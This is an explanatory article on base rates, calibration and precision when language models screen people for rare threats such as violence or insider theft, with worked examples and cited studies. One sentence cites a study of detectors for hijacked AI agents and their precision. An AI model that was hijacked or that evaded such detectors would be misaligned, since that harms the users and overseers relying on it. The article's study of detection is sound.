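# Base rates and calibration when language models assess rare individual threats

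## What is being predicted, and the terms needed to judge it

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person may commit a rare and serious act, such as a shooting, a terrorist attack or the theft of an employer's secrets. Psychologists, police officers and company security staff have long done this by hand, usually starting from a tip, a message or a change in someone's behaviour. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read part of this material. They can read far more text than any team of people could, and will usually give a numerical estimate of a person's risk if asked.

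Two things to judge are how often a model is right when it marks a person as dangerous, and whether its number can be treated as a probability, so that about one in a hundred of all the people given a 1% risk go on to do harm. A model may be a good guide to whom to look at first even if its percentages mean very little. Less obviously, the percentages may be exactly right but useless.

### Who uses models for this, and on whom

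Insider-threat detection searches employers' logs of staff activity on company systems for people who misuse their access. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) audits detectors that write out each day of activity as text. Developers fine-tune a language model (train it further) on the texts of workers with no recorded misuse. The detector then scores each day by how badly the model predicts its text, and the days the model predicts worst go to an analyst. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark built on a simulated company, tests a different design, in which a model first screens staff activity for anything suspicious and later gives a verdict.

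Governments screen travellers, suspects and tips from the public. The Department of Homeland Security's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, an entry in the US department's 2025 AI inventory, describes a tool border officers use to search social media for travellers who may pose a threat. An officer checks whatever the tool finds, and the output is never the sole basis for a decision. The entry classes the tool as natural language processing, which may or may not mean a large language model. It gives the tool's start date as January 2025 but lists pre-deployment testing as still in progress. A second entry, the Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, names a large language model, which summarises tips sent to the immigration agency and helps staff find the urgent ones. The department rates the social media tool "high-impact", but not the tip tool. Nextgov's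 *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the official definition of a high-impact system as one whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

Chatbot companies scan their users' conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and reasoning models, flag worrying accounts, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context. Some cases end in a *referral*, which means passing a person's details to the police or another authority. Rijo reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), and Wilkins reports that its competitor Anthropic has referred a user to the police (*Anthropic Reports User to the Police*,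 2026).

### Judging a text and predicting an act

A language model will answer either "Is this message a threat?" or "Will this person attack someone?" A competent reader can check the first answer immediately by reading the message, but only later events can show whether the second is right.

The FBI's system for sorting tips addresses a question of the first kind. The Department of Justice's 2023 AI inventory describes a score that "predicts the probability that a tip has lead value". Lead value includes things like a referral to a partner agency or a threat to life in the tip itself. The training data came from complaint reviewers' past work, so the *label*, the recorded outcome against which a prediction counts as right or wrong, is a reviewer's judgement of a tip. If the score were perfect, reviewers would find something worth pursuing in 30% of the tips scored at 30%. That would not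 show how many of the people named in those tips ever hurt anyone. And if reviewers habitually overlooked some kind of danger, even a perfect score would be low for tips that involved only that danger.

This matters because officials describe the tool in terms of threats. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Patel, the FBI's director, wrote that every tip now receives a lead value "to surface the highest threat-related calls". He also credited AI triage with stopping a school massacre in North Carolina. If his account is right, the tool helped in at least one important case, but calculating its error rates would require knowing how many dangerous tips the score put low in the queue and how many harmless ones it put at the top. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* describes records that the bureau released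 on request with a section on "scores" blacked out. In a legible 2019 email about two tips that the new procedure would have closed, an FBI technician warns colleagues not to expect that "the algorithm will catch everything".

Some government tools do predict an act. PATTERN estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, according to FedScoop's coverage of a later Justice Department inventory. The label, which records whether the former prisoner reoffended or at least was caught reoffending, is available months or years after the prediction.

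Detecting threatening messages accurately does not make a classifier good at predicting attacks, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 users of a service write an explicit threat in a year, and 5 of them attack someone. Another 5 users attack someone without having written anything threatening. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 threats and nothing else would detect threats perfectly, but only 1 in 200 of the people it flagged would attack someone, and it would miss half the attackers. Better threat detection could not improve either figure. The messages may not contain anything that distinguishes the 5 who attack from the other 995.

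A classifier that separates the manifestos of known attackers from ordinary blog posts will tend to do well, since the two kinds of writing differ in almost every way. But success on that comparison is weak evidence that the classifier can tell an angry extremist who will attack from an equally angry one who won't, which is what an investigator needs.

OpenAI's reviewers determine whether flagged activity breaks its policies "and/or indicates that a user may carry out an act of violence". The first question is about a text and the second is about a future act, so the answers can differ. In June 2025 the company banned the account of a user who later carried out an attack. OpenAI wrote in a letter to a government minister that, at the time of the ban, it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that would have justified going to the police.

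The day-by-day scores from employers' logs measure how unusual a day was, so they belong to neither kind. Theft can make a day unusual, but so can a new job title, a deadline or a week of covering for a sick colleague, and the method doesn't convert how hard a day was to predict into a probability of wrongdoing.

### A thousand people

Most of the terms needed to judge such a system come out of one small table. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. A model gives each of them a *risk score*, a number or grade that may or may not be a true probability. Somebody has set a *threshold*, the score above which the system flags a person for review or action. The result:

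| | Real threats | Harmless people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the population that will commit the act in the period in question. Here it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

The *detection rate*, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real threats that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless people that the system flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Each rate is calculated from a single column, so neither depends on how many people are in the other column.

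*Precision*, also known as positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are real threats. In the top row of the table, that is 80 out of 170, or 47%. This figure matters most to someone who has just been flagged, or to the officer deciding whether to knock on the door. People often confuse it with the false alarm rate. More than half of the alarms in this table are false even though the false alarm rate is 10%, which is easily misread as meaning that nine in ten alarms are genuine.

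The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common a signal is among real threats than among harmless people. A flag that appears among 80% of real threats and 10% of harmless people has a likelihood ratio of 8. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines this ratio with the base rate to give the precision.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here, though product announcements tend to favour it. The system gets 890 of the 1,000 people right, or 89%, while a system that flagged nobody would get 900 right. Composite measures can mislead too, including F1, one of the most common, which is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. *OrgForge-IT* found that some models with equivalent F1 on their verdicts were usable in practice and others were not, because they differed in how often they raised false alarms on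 baseline activity.

The threshold is a choice, and moving it changes every figure in the table except the base rate. A lower threshold flags more of the 100 but also more of the 900. The threshold also determines what reviewers see. The FBI puts its highest-scoring tips first in the queue for human review, but according to the Department of Justice, only social media posts above a set score go to reviewers. Reviewers don't see dangerous posts that score below that threshold, so they have no occasion to notice the mistake.

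### Ranking people and stating their risk

*Discrimination*, in the statistical sense, is how well a score ranks real threats above harmless people. The usual summary is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen real threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless person, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 if the score ranks people at random and 1 if every threat outscores every harmless person.

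*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and the frequencies that people later observe. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, give the standard definition: a score is calibrated over a population if, for every value r that it takes,

P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r

where Y = 1 means that the event happens. Among all the people with a score of 0.05, in other words, 5% commit the act. The condition concerns groups. A single person either attacks or doesn't, and neither outcome can show that a forecast of 5% was wrong.

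Two invented scores show how much these properties differ. In an imagined population of 10,000 people, the true risk is 0.1% for 9,000, 1% for 900 and 5% for 100. On average, 23 people will commit the act (9, 9 and 5 from the three groups).

The first score ranks everyone correctly by risk but overstates each risk tenfold, at 1%, 10% and 50%. Its AUC is about 0.76, the same as if it had stated the true risks, because multiplying every score by ten doesn't change their order. Even a perfect ordering of risks doesn't bring the AUC to 1 here, because most of the riskiest 100 people never do anything and 9 of the 23 offenders come from the lowest-risk group. The score is still useful to investigators with time for 100 interviews, because it leads them to 5 of the 23. But a police chief who took its percentages literally would expect 50 attackers among those 100 people, and might act on that estimate.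 Dividing by ten corrects the percentages, but finding out that ten is the right number requires outcome data.

The second score gives all 10,000 people the base rate, 0.23%. It is calibrated because 0.23% of the people with that score do commit the act. Cruz and colleagues point out that any constant score set at the average outcome is calibrated by definition. But because everyone has the same score, its AUC is 0.5, and using it to choose 100 people to interview is the same as choosing them at random. On average, it would take more than four such groups of 100 to find one real threat.

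*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), which tested language models on prediction tasks without giving them worked examples, found that the models often misjudge the absolute scale of risk even when they rank cases well. A badly calibrated score can still be good enough to order a queue, but not to trigger a referral at "20% or more" or to be reported to a police officer as a percentage.

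### A base rate of what, among whom, by when

A base rate is meaningful only for a specified population, act and period. If 5 of a company's 50,000 employees steal trade secrets in a given year, the base rate is 1 in 10,000. Over five years, at the same pace and with a different culprit each time, it rises to 1 in 2,000. If the act is instead any copying of confidential files to a private account, and 500 employees do that each year, the annual rate is 1 in 100, a hundred times the rate for theft. Among only the 2,000 employees who have handed in their notice, the annual rate of theft is 1 in 500 if they include 4 of the 5 thieves.

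The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. A detector that scores days of activity faces some 12.5 million working days a year at this company. If each thief shows detectable signs on two of them, the base rate per day is 1 in 1.25 million. Tests seldom use base rates this low. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used artificial system logs in which 1% of the messages were threats, to measure accuracy within an acceptable margin of error. This is an *enriched test set*, in which threats are far more common than in the population to be screened. Enrichment is a sensible way to measure detection and false alarm rates, which require many examples of both threats and harmless activity, but the precision measured this way applies only to the test set.

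Calibration depends on the population in the same way. One set of risk scores cannot, in general, be calibrated to several different populations at once. For this reason, when Cruz and colleagues asked models to estimate facts about individuals in US census data, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, they began each prompt by stating that the person had responded to a survey of US residents in 2018. An analyst who pastes in a stranger's messages and asks how likely this person is to turn violent has not specified the population, the period, or what counts as violent, which could be anything from a shove to a massacre. The model will probably return a percentage anyway, but no one could check it against any particular frequency.

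## How a low base rate determines what an alarm means

How much an alarm about a person should worry anyone depends on how common real threats were among the people screened. Bayes' rule makes this exact, and it is simplest when written with odds. The odds compare the number of threats in a group with the number of harmless people, so a group with 1 threat for every 99 harmless people has odds of 1 to 99, which is the same as a probability of 1%. The rule is:

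posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come directly from the base rate. The posterior odds are the odds that a flagged person is a threat, and converting them to a probability gives the precision.

### One million people, ten attackers

In a hypothetical city of one million people, 10 will carry out an attack in the coming year. A model reads everyone's posts and flags 90% of the future attackers and 1% of everyone else. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 90, which is very good. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives ratios of roughly 2 to 6 for the tools that US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial.

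prior odds = 10 / 999,990, or about 1 to 100,000

posterior odds = 90 × 1/100,000, or about 1 to 1,100

precision = about 0.09%

Counting people gives the same answer. The model flags 9 of the 10 attackers and 1% of the 999,990 harmless people, which is about 10,000 people. About one in every 1,100 people flagged is therefore an attacker.

A flagged resident is about 90 times as likely to attack as a resident picked at random, but the risk is still small, at about 1 in 1,100 compared with 1 in 100,000. For someone the model doesn't flag, the risk drops to about 1 in a million.

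Catching more attackers barely raises precision. If the model caught all 10, precision would rise from 0.09% to 0.1%, while cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would raise it to about 0.9%. For half the alarms to be genuine, the likelihood ratio must equal the inverse of the prior odds, which is about 100,000 here. A model that still caught 90% of attackers could then flag no more than 9 harmless people in the whole city.

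Pollanen gives the general formula. To reach a precision of *a* when the base rate is *b*, a system needs

likelihood ratio ≥ [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − b) / b]

At a base rate of 1%, a system's true positive rate must be 99 times its false positive rate to reach a precision of 50%, and 891 times to reach 90%. These ratios don't depend on how the system works, so they apply equally to a points table, a neural network and an experienced detective.

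### The base-rate fallacy

People who ignore the base rate when they judge evidence commit the base-rate fallacy. Meehl and Rosen (1955) gave an early warning about this in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, arguing that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would.

By that standard the model in the city fails badly, because it makes about 10,000 mistakes, compared with 10 for flagging nobody. It would make fewer mistakes than flagging nobody only if its precision were above 50%, meaning that it flagged more attackers than harmless people. Vrieze and Grove (2008) state more generally that the further the base rate is from one half, the more valid a predictor must be to improve on "betting the base rates", which means predicting the more common outcome for everybody.

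The result means that nobody can judge a test without knowing the base rate, yet Meehl and Rosen complained that in the clinical literature of their day base rates were "virtually never reported". It doesn't show that screening is pointless, because it depends on counting a missed attack as no worse than a false alarm, which hardly anyone would accept.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, studied how people make intuitive judgments. They told one group of subjects that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told a second group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

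By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times the first group's, because the likelihood ratio of a given description is the same for both. If the first group should answer 50% for a description, the second should answer about 84%. The groups' average answers were 50% and 55%.

When the subjects had no description, they answered correctly, with 30% in one group and 70% in the other. One description, of an able and well-liked man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, yet the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. The irrelevant detail led people to ignore a base rate that they used correctly without it.

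People seem to neglect base rates even when they have little faith in the evidence. In another experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a personality sketch of Tom W., a tidy-minded and rather unsociable student. More than 95% of them thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group estimated that about three times as many students were in humanities and education. The sketch came from a kind of personality test that the graduate students considered a poor guide. An analyst reading a file of someone's bitter messages is in a similar position, because the file contains vivid material about one person but doesn't show how many harmless people write like that.

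Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from two break-ins. If a detector caught every break-in and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be genuine. If it had a detection rate of 70%, 58% would still be genuine. But at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, even if the detector missed nothing. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such systems much more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

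He then compared this requirement with the published results of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. He also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he based his guess on research into operators of industrial plants.

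Acting on every alarm is expensive, but a detector is useless if all its alarms are ignored. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals as a middle course. The most common reply to the base-rate problem also relies on waiting for more evidence.

### Does screening in stages solve the problem?

One reply is that nobody would send the police to 10,000 homes because of one model's output. The flagged people would go through a second check, and those still flagged would go through a third, before anyone acted. OpenAI uses a broadly similar process, in which staff read what automated tools have flagged.

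The reply is correct if the checks are independent. Suppose the second and third checks each flag 90% of attackers and 1% of harmless people, just as the first does. Each check then multiplies the odds that a flagged person is an attacker by 90. After two checks, 8.1 attackers and 100 harmless people remain on average, so precision is 7.5%. After three, 7.3 attackers and 1 harmless person remain, and precision is 88%. However, the detection rate falls from 90% to 73%, because each check misses a tenth of the attackers who reach it.

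The calculation depends on an assumption called conditional independence. For harmless people it says:

P(second check flags | harmless, first check flagged) = P(second check flags | harmless)

In words, a harmless person whom the first check flagged is no more likely than any other harmless person to set off the second. The same has to hold among attackers. (Over the whole city the checks will of course tend to agree, because both of them flag attackers more often. The independence has to hold within each group.)

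The two models' errors are unlikely to be independent if both read the same posts. The 10,000 harmless people whom the first model flagged are not a random sample of the city. They might include novelists drafting murder scenes, teenagers quoting lyrics and people furious with a former employer. A second model may well misjudge the same posts.

A small overlap between the checks' false alarms is enough to ruin the result. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from people who write in a way that sets off every check, while the other 9,000 are random and differ from one check to the next. Each check still has a false alarm rate of 1% when tested alone.

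| Checks passed | Attackers still flagged | Harmless people still flagged, if checks are independent | Precision | Harmless people still flagged, if 1,000 set off every check | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 1,081 | 0.74% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1 | 88% | 1,001 | 0.72% |

With the shared blind spot, the third check makes precision slightly worse. It clears 80 more harmless people but also misses some attackers, and nearly 1,000 of the harmless people still flagged would be flagged by every further check of this kind. Dependence among the attackers is less harmful. If every check flags the same 9 of the 10 attackers, the detection rate stays at 90% however many checks there are, but the tenth attacker gets past all of them.

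The closest measurements of how much language models' mistakes overlap come from other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies. So replacing each stage with a better model could reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

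One of their experiments is fairly close to screening people. They had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm picks a model at random and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by all 20 firms. In the simulation, about 20% were. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared error doesn't explain every rejection, but the result shows that a second or even a tenth opinion may add little when similar models read the same document.

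Panels of models show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

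In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three companies' models, all now old. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three leaned towards expecting the event to happen. The correlation probably overstates the problem, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. For rare threats, the shared lean is more worrying than the correlation, because overestimating is the serious mistake.

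Human reviewers may be less independent of the models than they seem. Spiro also found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT came out closely matched the models' across five subject areas, and suggested that the models had learned human biases from their training data. Five data points are thin evidence, but even without it, a reviewer who reads only the posts the model flagged, and knows that it flagged them, has little chance of judging them independently.

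A check that uses different evidence is more promising. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven model judges with a separate verification signal made the panel more accurate, but all of the gain came from close votes, because a single outside vote can't overturn six judges who agree. In a staged screen, a person must fail every check to be flagged, so one outside check can clear someone who failed all the others. An interview, or a conversation with someone who knows the person, could clear a novelist when no reading of the manuscript would. Staging is therefore sound when the stages bring in new facts, but somebody has to make those enquiries about thousands of people, which limits its scale.

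Requiring many warning signs at once can still produce many false alarms if any combination of signs counts. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system with 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 innocent people per million. In the imagined city, precision would be about 4% even if the system also caught all 10 attackers. These figures assume that the indicators are independent. A model that searches years of someone's messages for anything suspicious has much the same problem, because there are so many possible coincidences for it to find.

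### Starting from a tip-off

The second reply is that threat assessment rarely starts with a whole city. A teacher, a colleague or a relative reports someone, and only then does an assessor look at what the person has written. If 1 in 100 of the people reported will go on to attack, the same model gives a very different answer:

posterior odds = 1/99 × 90 = 0.91, so precision = about 48%

Of 1,000 people reported, 10 are attackers and 990 are harmless. The model flags 9 of the 10 attackers and about 10 of the harmless people. Nearly one in two alarms is now genuine, up from one in 1,100, although the model has not changed.

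*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same figures for defences against fraud. At a base rate of 1%, a defence that stops 900 of 1,000 attacks and interrupts 990 harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would need a false alarm rate ten times lower to reach about the same precision. The paper suggests confining checks to high-value decisions, which raises the effective base rate, as a tip-off does.

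The tip-off in this example is itself very strong evidence. To raise the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, it must have a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, more than ten times the model's. Whether real tips are that strong is an empirical question, and the answer depends on who is reporting and why. If a publicity campaign brought in ten times as many reports but no more attackers, the base rate among the people reported would fall to 1 in 1,000 and precision to about 8%.

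Dependence is also a problem here, because the calculation assumed that the model flags 1% of harmless people who have been reported, the same as in the general population. People often report someone because of what that person wrote, and the model then scores the same words. If it flags 20% of the harmless people reported, precision falls from 48% to about 4%. The assessor has in effect counted one alarming message twice. This is less of a problem when the tip is about something outside the text, such as an attempt to buy a weapon.

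Screening everyone can find attackers whom nobody has reported. If only 5 of the city's 10 attackers are reported, a model applied only to reported people will find at most 4 or 5 of them. The same model applied to everyone finds 9, but it also flags 10,000 harmless people. Organisations that want to find the extra attackers have to decide what they can reasonably do to those 10,000 people, and a quiet second look is easier to justify than a police visit.

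When a service screens all its users, a flag is roughly equivalent to a weak tip, and so is a reason to look for other evidence. When police assess someone already reported, a flag may justify much more than that. But the absence of a flag also needs more care with reported people, because about 1 in 980 of those the model does not flag will attack, some 100 times the risk for an ordinary resident.

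### When harmless people write the same things

The discussion so far has taken the model's error rates as given. Better models will have lower error rates, because they may notice details that a weaker model misses or understand that a threat is a quotation from a film, but the text itself limits how low those rates can go.

Suppose the 1,000 people in the earlier example who wrote explicit threats had all posted the same sentence. A model that saw only that sentence would have to give the 5 attackers the same score as the other 995. How strongly a text indicates an attacker depends on how much more often attackers write it than harmless people do, and a model can't change that ratio by reading the text more skillfully.

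Real messages are rarely identical, so the limit is less severe in practice, and nobody knows exactly where it is. But a model's usefulness depends on how well it handles near-identical cases. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, one detector's precision at a 2% attack rate was 11.7% against ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% against harmless look-alikes.

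Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't avoid this. Pollanen shows that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order also keeps the likelihood ratio at every threshold.

The limit can also be lower for some groups than for others. Suppose half of the attackers in each of two groups show a warning sign, but so do 1% of harmless people in the first group and 5% in the second, perhaps because the police record more about the second group or because its slang sounds more violent. The likelihood ratio is then 50 in the first group and 10 in the second. If 1 in 1,000 people in each group is an attacker, precision is about 5% in the first and 1% in the second. Pollanen proves a version of this for tools that count risk markers such as past arrests, and calls it the "surveillance ceiling". The proof assumes that attackers show the markers equally often in both groups. If attackers in the more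 heavily policed group show them more often too, the gap may narrow.

Some texts have very high likelihood ratios. Very few harmless people write down the name of a school, a date, a route through the building and the gun they have bought for the attack. OpenAI's test of "credible and imminent planning" seems aimed at evidence like this. A system that flagged only messages of this kind might catch 3 of the city's 10 attackers and flag 3 harmless people, a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. Half of its flags would be correct, but it would miss the 7 attackers who never wrote their plans down.

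## How a language model produces a risk score, and how well calibrated it is

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no internal value labelled as a person's risk, so whoever builds a screening system has to choose how to get a number out of it. When Cruz and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini the same question about the same people in two ways, its scores were off by an average of 24 percentage points with one way of asking and 5 with the other.

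The main ways to get a risk score from a language model are to read the probabilities of the model's answer tokens, ask it for a percentage, sample its answer many times, have it fill in a checklist, or train a classifier on past cases.

### Reading the probabilities of answer tokens

Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a prompt describes a person, asks whether they will commit an act of violence in the coming year, and offers the answers A (yes) and B (no). The score is then

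r = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Dividing by the sum removes the probability given to any answer other than A or B. The order of the options can change a model's answer, so Cruz and colleagues ran each question in every order and averaged the scores.

This kind of score can in principle be as small as 1 in 100,000. But it is the probability that the model writes "A", which equals the probability of violence only if training happened to make the two match. Developers also need access to the token probabilities, which some companies' services don't provide.

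Using the probability of the answer token as a risk score works badly when a model reasons before it answers, as most current models do. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked two open models whether 3,228 hospital patients would die during their stay. When the models answered immediately, the probability of the likelier answer ranged from 50% to 100%. When they wrote out their reasoning first, it clustered near 100%, and for gpt-oss-120b the lowest value for any patient was 99.98%. About 72% of that model's explanations ended with a verdict, for example that the patient was likely to die, and the answer token then did little more than repeat it. The token probability then measures how predictable the answer is once the conclusion has been written, which makes it almost useless for ranking people by risk.

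### Asking for a percentage

An analyst using a chatbot will probably just ask for a number. The model writes the percentage as text, so the habits it learned from human writing affect the number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research finding that people tend to round probabilities to multiples of 5 and to understand such numbers as approximate.

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) measured rounding in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered questions on general knowledge and mathematics and gave their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right. Confidence in an answer is different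 from the risk of a future event, but models probably round their risk estimates too.

Rounding distorts a score far more when the event is rare. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is 0.001%. On a scale of whole percentages, the nearest answers are 0, which would mean that an attack is impossible, and 1, which is a thousand times too high. If the model answered 1 for everyone in the imagined city of a million people, the scores would imply 10,000 attackers, when there are 10. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 was better than 0 to 100 at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it would be worse for rare threats, because its lowest step above zero is 5%.

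Allowing decimals helps a little. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, allowed them when asking GPT-6.1 Sol for five estimates of the chance that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, which are smaller but still familiar numbers. A prompt could also ask for odds in the form "1 in N", which makes 1 in 100,000 as easy to write as 1 in 100. This solves the notation problem, but it doesn't establish whether the model can tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, and the model may well overuse certain values of N too.

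Some systems will give an officer a phrase instead of a number. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, showed nine models the output of simulated forecasts and had them choose among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for giving stronger phrases to likelier events, and it used the phrases with meanings close to those experts assign them. The next best model scored 0.78, and the worst scored far lower. Giving the models the exact figures, so they didn't have to work them out, made no difference. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* calls this score calibration, but it measures how consistently a model orders the phrases, and nobody checked the forecasts against real events.

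The lowest likelihood in that experiment was 5%, so anyone limited to those seven phrases would have to describe risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 in the same words. The models were also poor at conveying how firm a forecast was. Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this, and all nine mostly used phrases like "somewhat certain" whatever the data showed. An officer might therefore read nearly the same sentence whether the forecast was a guess from one angry post or an estimate from years of records.

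### Sampling repeated answers

Another way to produce a score is to ask the model the same yes-or-no question many times, with some randomness in its output, and take the share of "yes" answers. If 3 out of 10 answers are "yes", the score is 30%. This method doesn't require access to token probabilities, and it can give a graded score even when the model reasons before answering, because different runs may reach different conclusions.

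Jang and colleagues sampled each model 10 times per patient. gpt-oss-120b ranked the patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76, but its scores were off by 24 points on average. Qwen3-14B had an AUC of 0.69 and an average error of 58 points. Telling the models to weigh the evidence for both outcomes reduced these errors by only 3 points and 1 point, respectively. Sampling may also have less of an advantage over asking for a probability directly in newer models. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), where models exchanged probabilities about their own possible actions, 10 samples worked better than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini but not, overall, for the newer GPT-5.4-nano.

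A more basic difficulty is that how often the model answers "yes" across runs isn't an estimate of the person's risk. If 100 people each have a 5% risk of committing an attack, about 95 of them will do nothing, so the best yes-or-no answer for each is "no". A model that reasons well should therefore answer "no" on every run, which gives a score of 0% both to someone with a 5% risk and to someone with a 0.001% risk. The score would match the 5% risk only if the model answered "yes" at random on 5% of its runs, which the question doesn't ask it to do. Sampling mostly measures how much the model's answers vary, and they vary most in cases near its borderline between yes and no.

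The number of samples also limits how small a nonzero score can be. With ten samples, the smallest is 10%. If a model answered "yes" at a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would take about 300,000 runs per person to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes". *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and develops a test for methods that need less computation. Those methods estimate how rarely a model produces a given harmful output. A similar technique might recover a tiny probability of "yes", but that probability would still describe the model's output and not the person.

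### Filling in a checklist

A model can also look for specific facts and let a formula calculate the score. The developer writes a list of items, such as whether the person has named a target, tried to get a weapon or said goodbye to relatives. The model marks each one as present, absent or unknown and quotes the passage it relied on, and the formula adds up the points. Human assessors have long used such lists, including for terrorist risk. The method is attractive because a reviewer can check every item against the file and the model never has to state a probability.

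A total of 7 out of 10 points doesn't mean a 70% risk. To learn what risk it does correspond to, researchers have to follow up people who scored 7. Scoring individual items can also introduce errors. If a file doesn't mention weapons and the model marks "tried to get a weapon" as absent, it treats missing information as evidence of lower risk. The model can also count one remark several times. "They'll all pay on Friday" might count as a grievance, a target and a date, although it is a single piece of evidence and may be a joke.

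### Training a classifier

The remaining method is to train a program to predict outcomes from past cases whose outcomes are known. The program can be a simple statistical model that uses facts from the file, or a language model with an added component, called a prediction head, that outputs a score. *CURA* (2026) proposes further training to improve the calibration of language models of this kind that estimate patients' risks from clinical notes.

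A trained classifier's score approximates the share of similar training cases that had the outcome. With enough data from the right population, the score is a very good estimate of risk. Cruz and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard method for tables of data, on 1.5 million census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its average calibration error rounded to zero, and it ranked people better than any of the language models.

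About 37% of the people in that survey earned more than $50,000, so the data for training XGBoost included roughly 550,000 high earners. A sample of 1.5 million people would contain about 15 attackers at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. To get enough examples, developers usually have to train on data in which threats are much more common than in the population. If half the training cases are threats, the classifier effectively starts from a base rate of 50%, and someone has to correct its scores before using them as probabilities.

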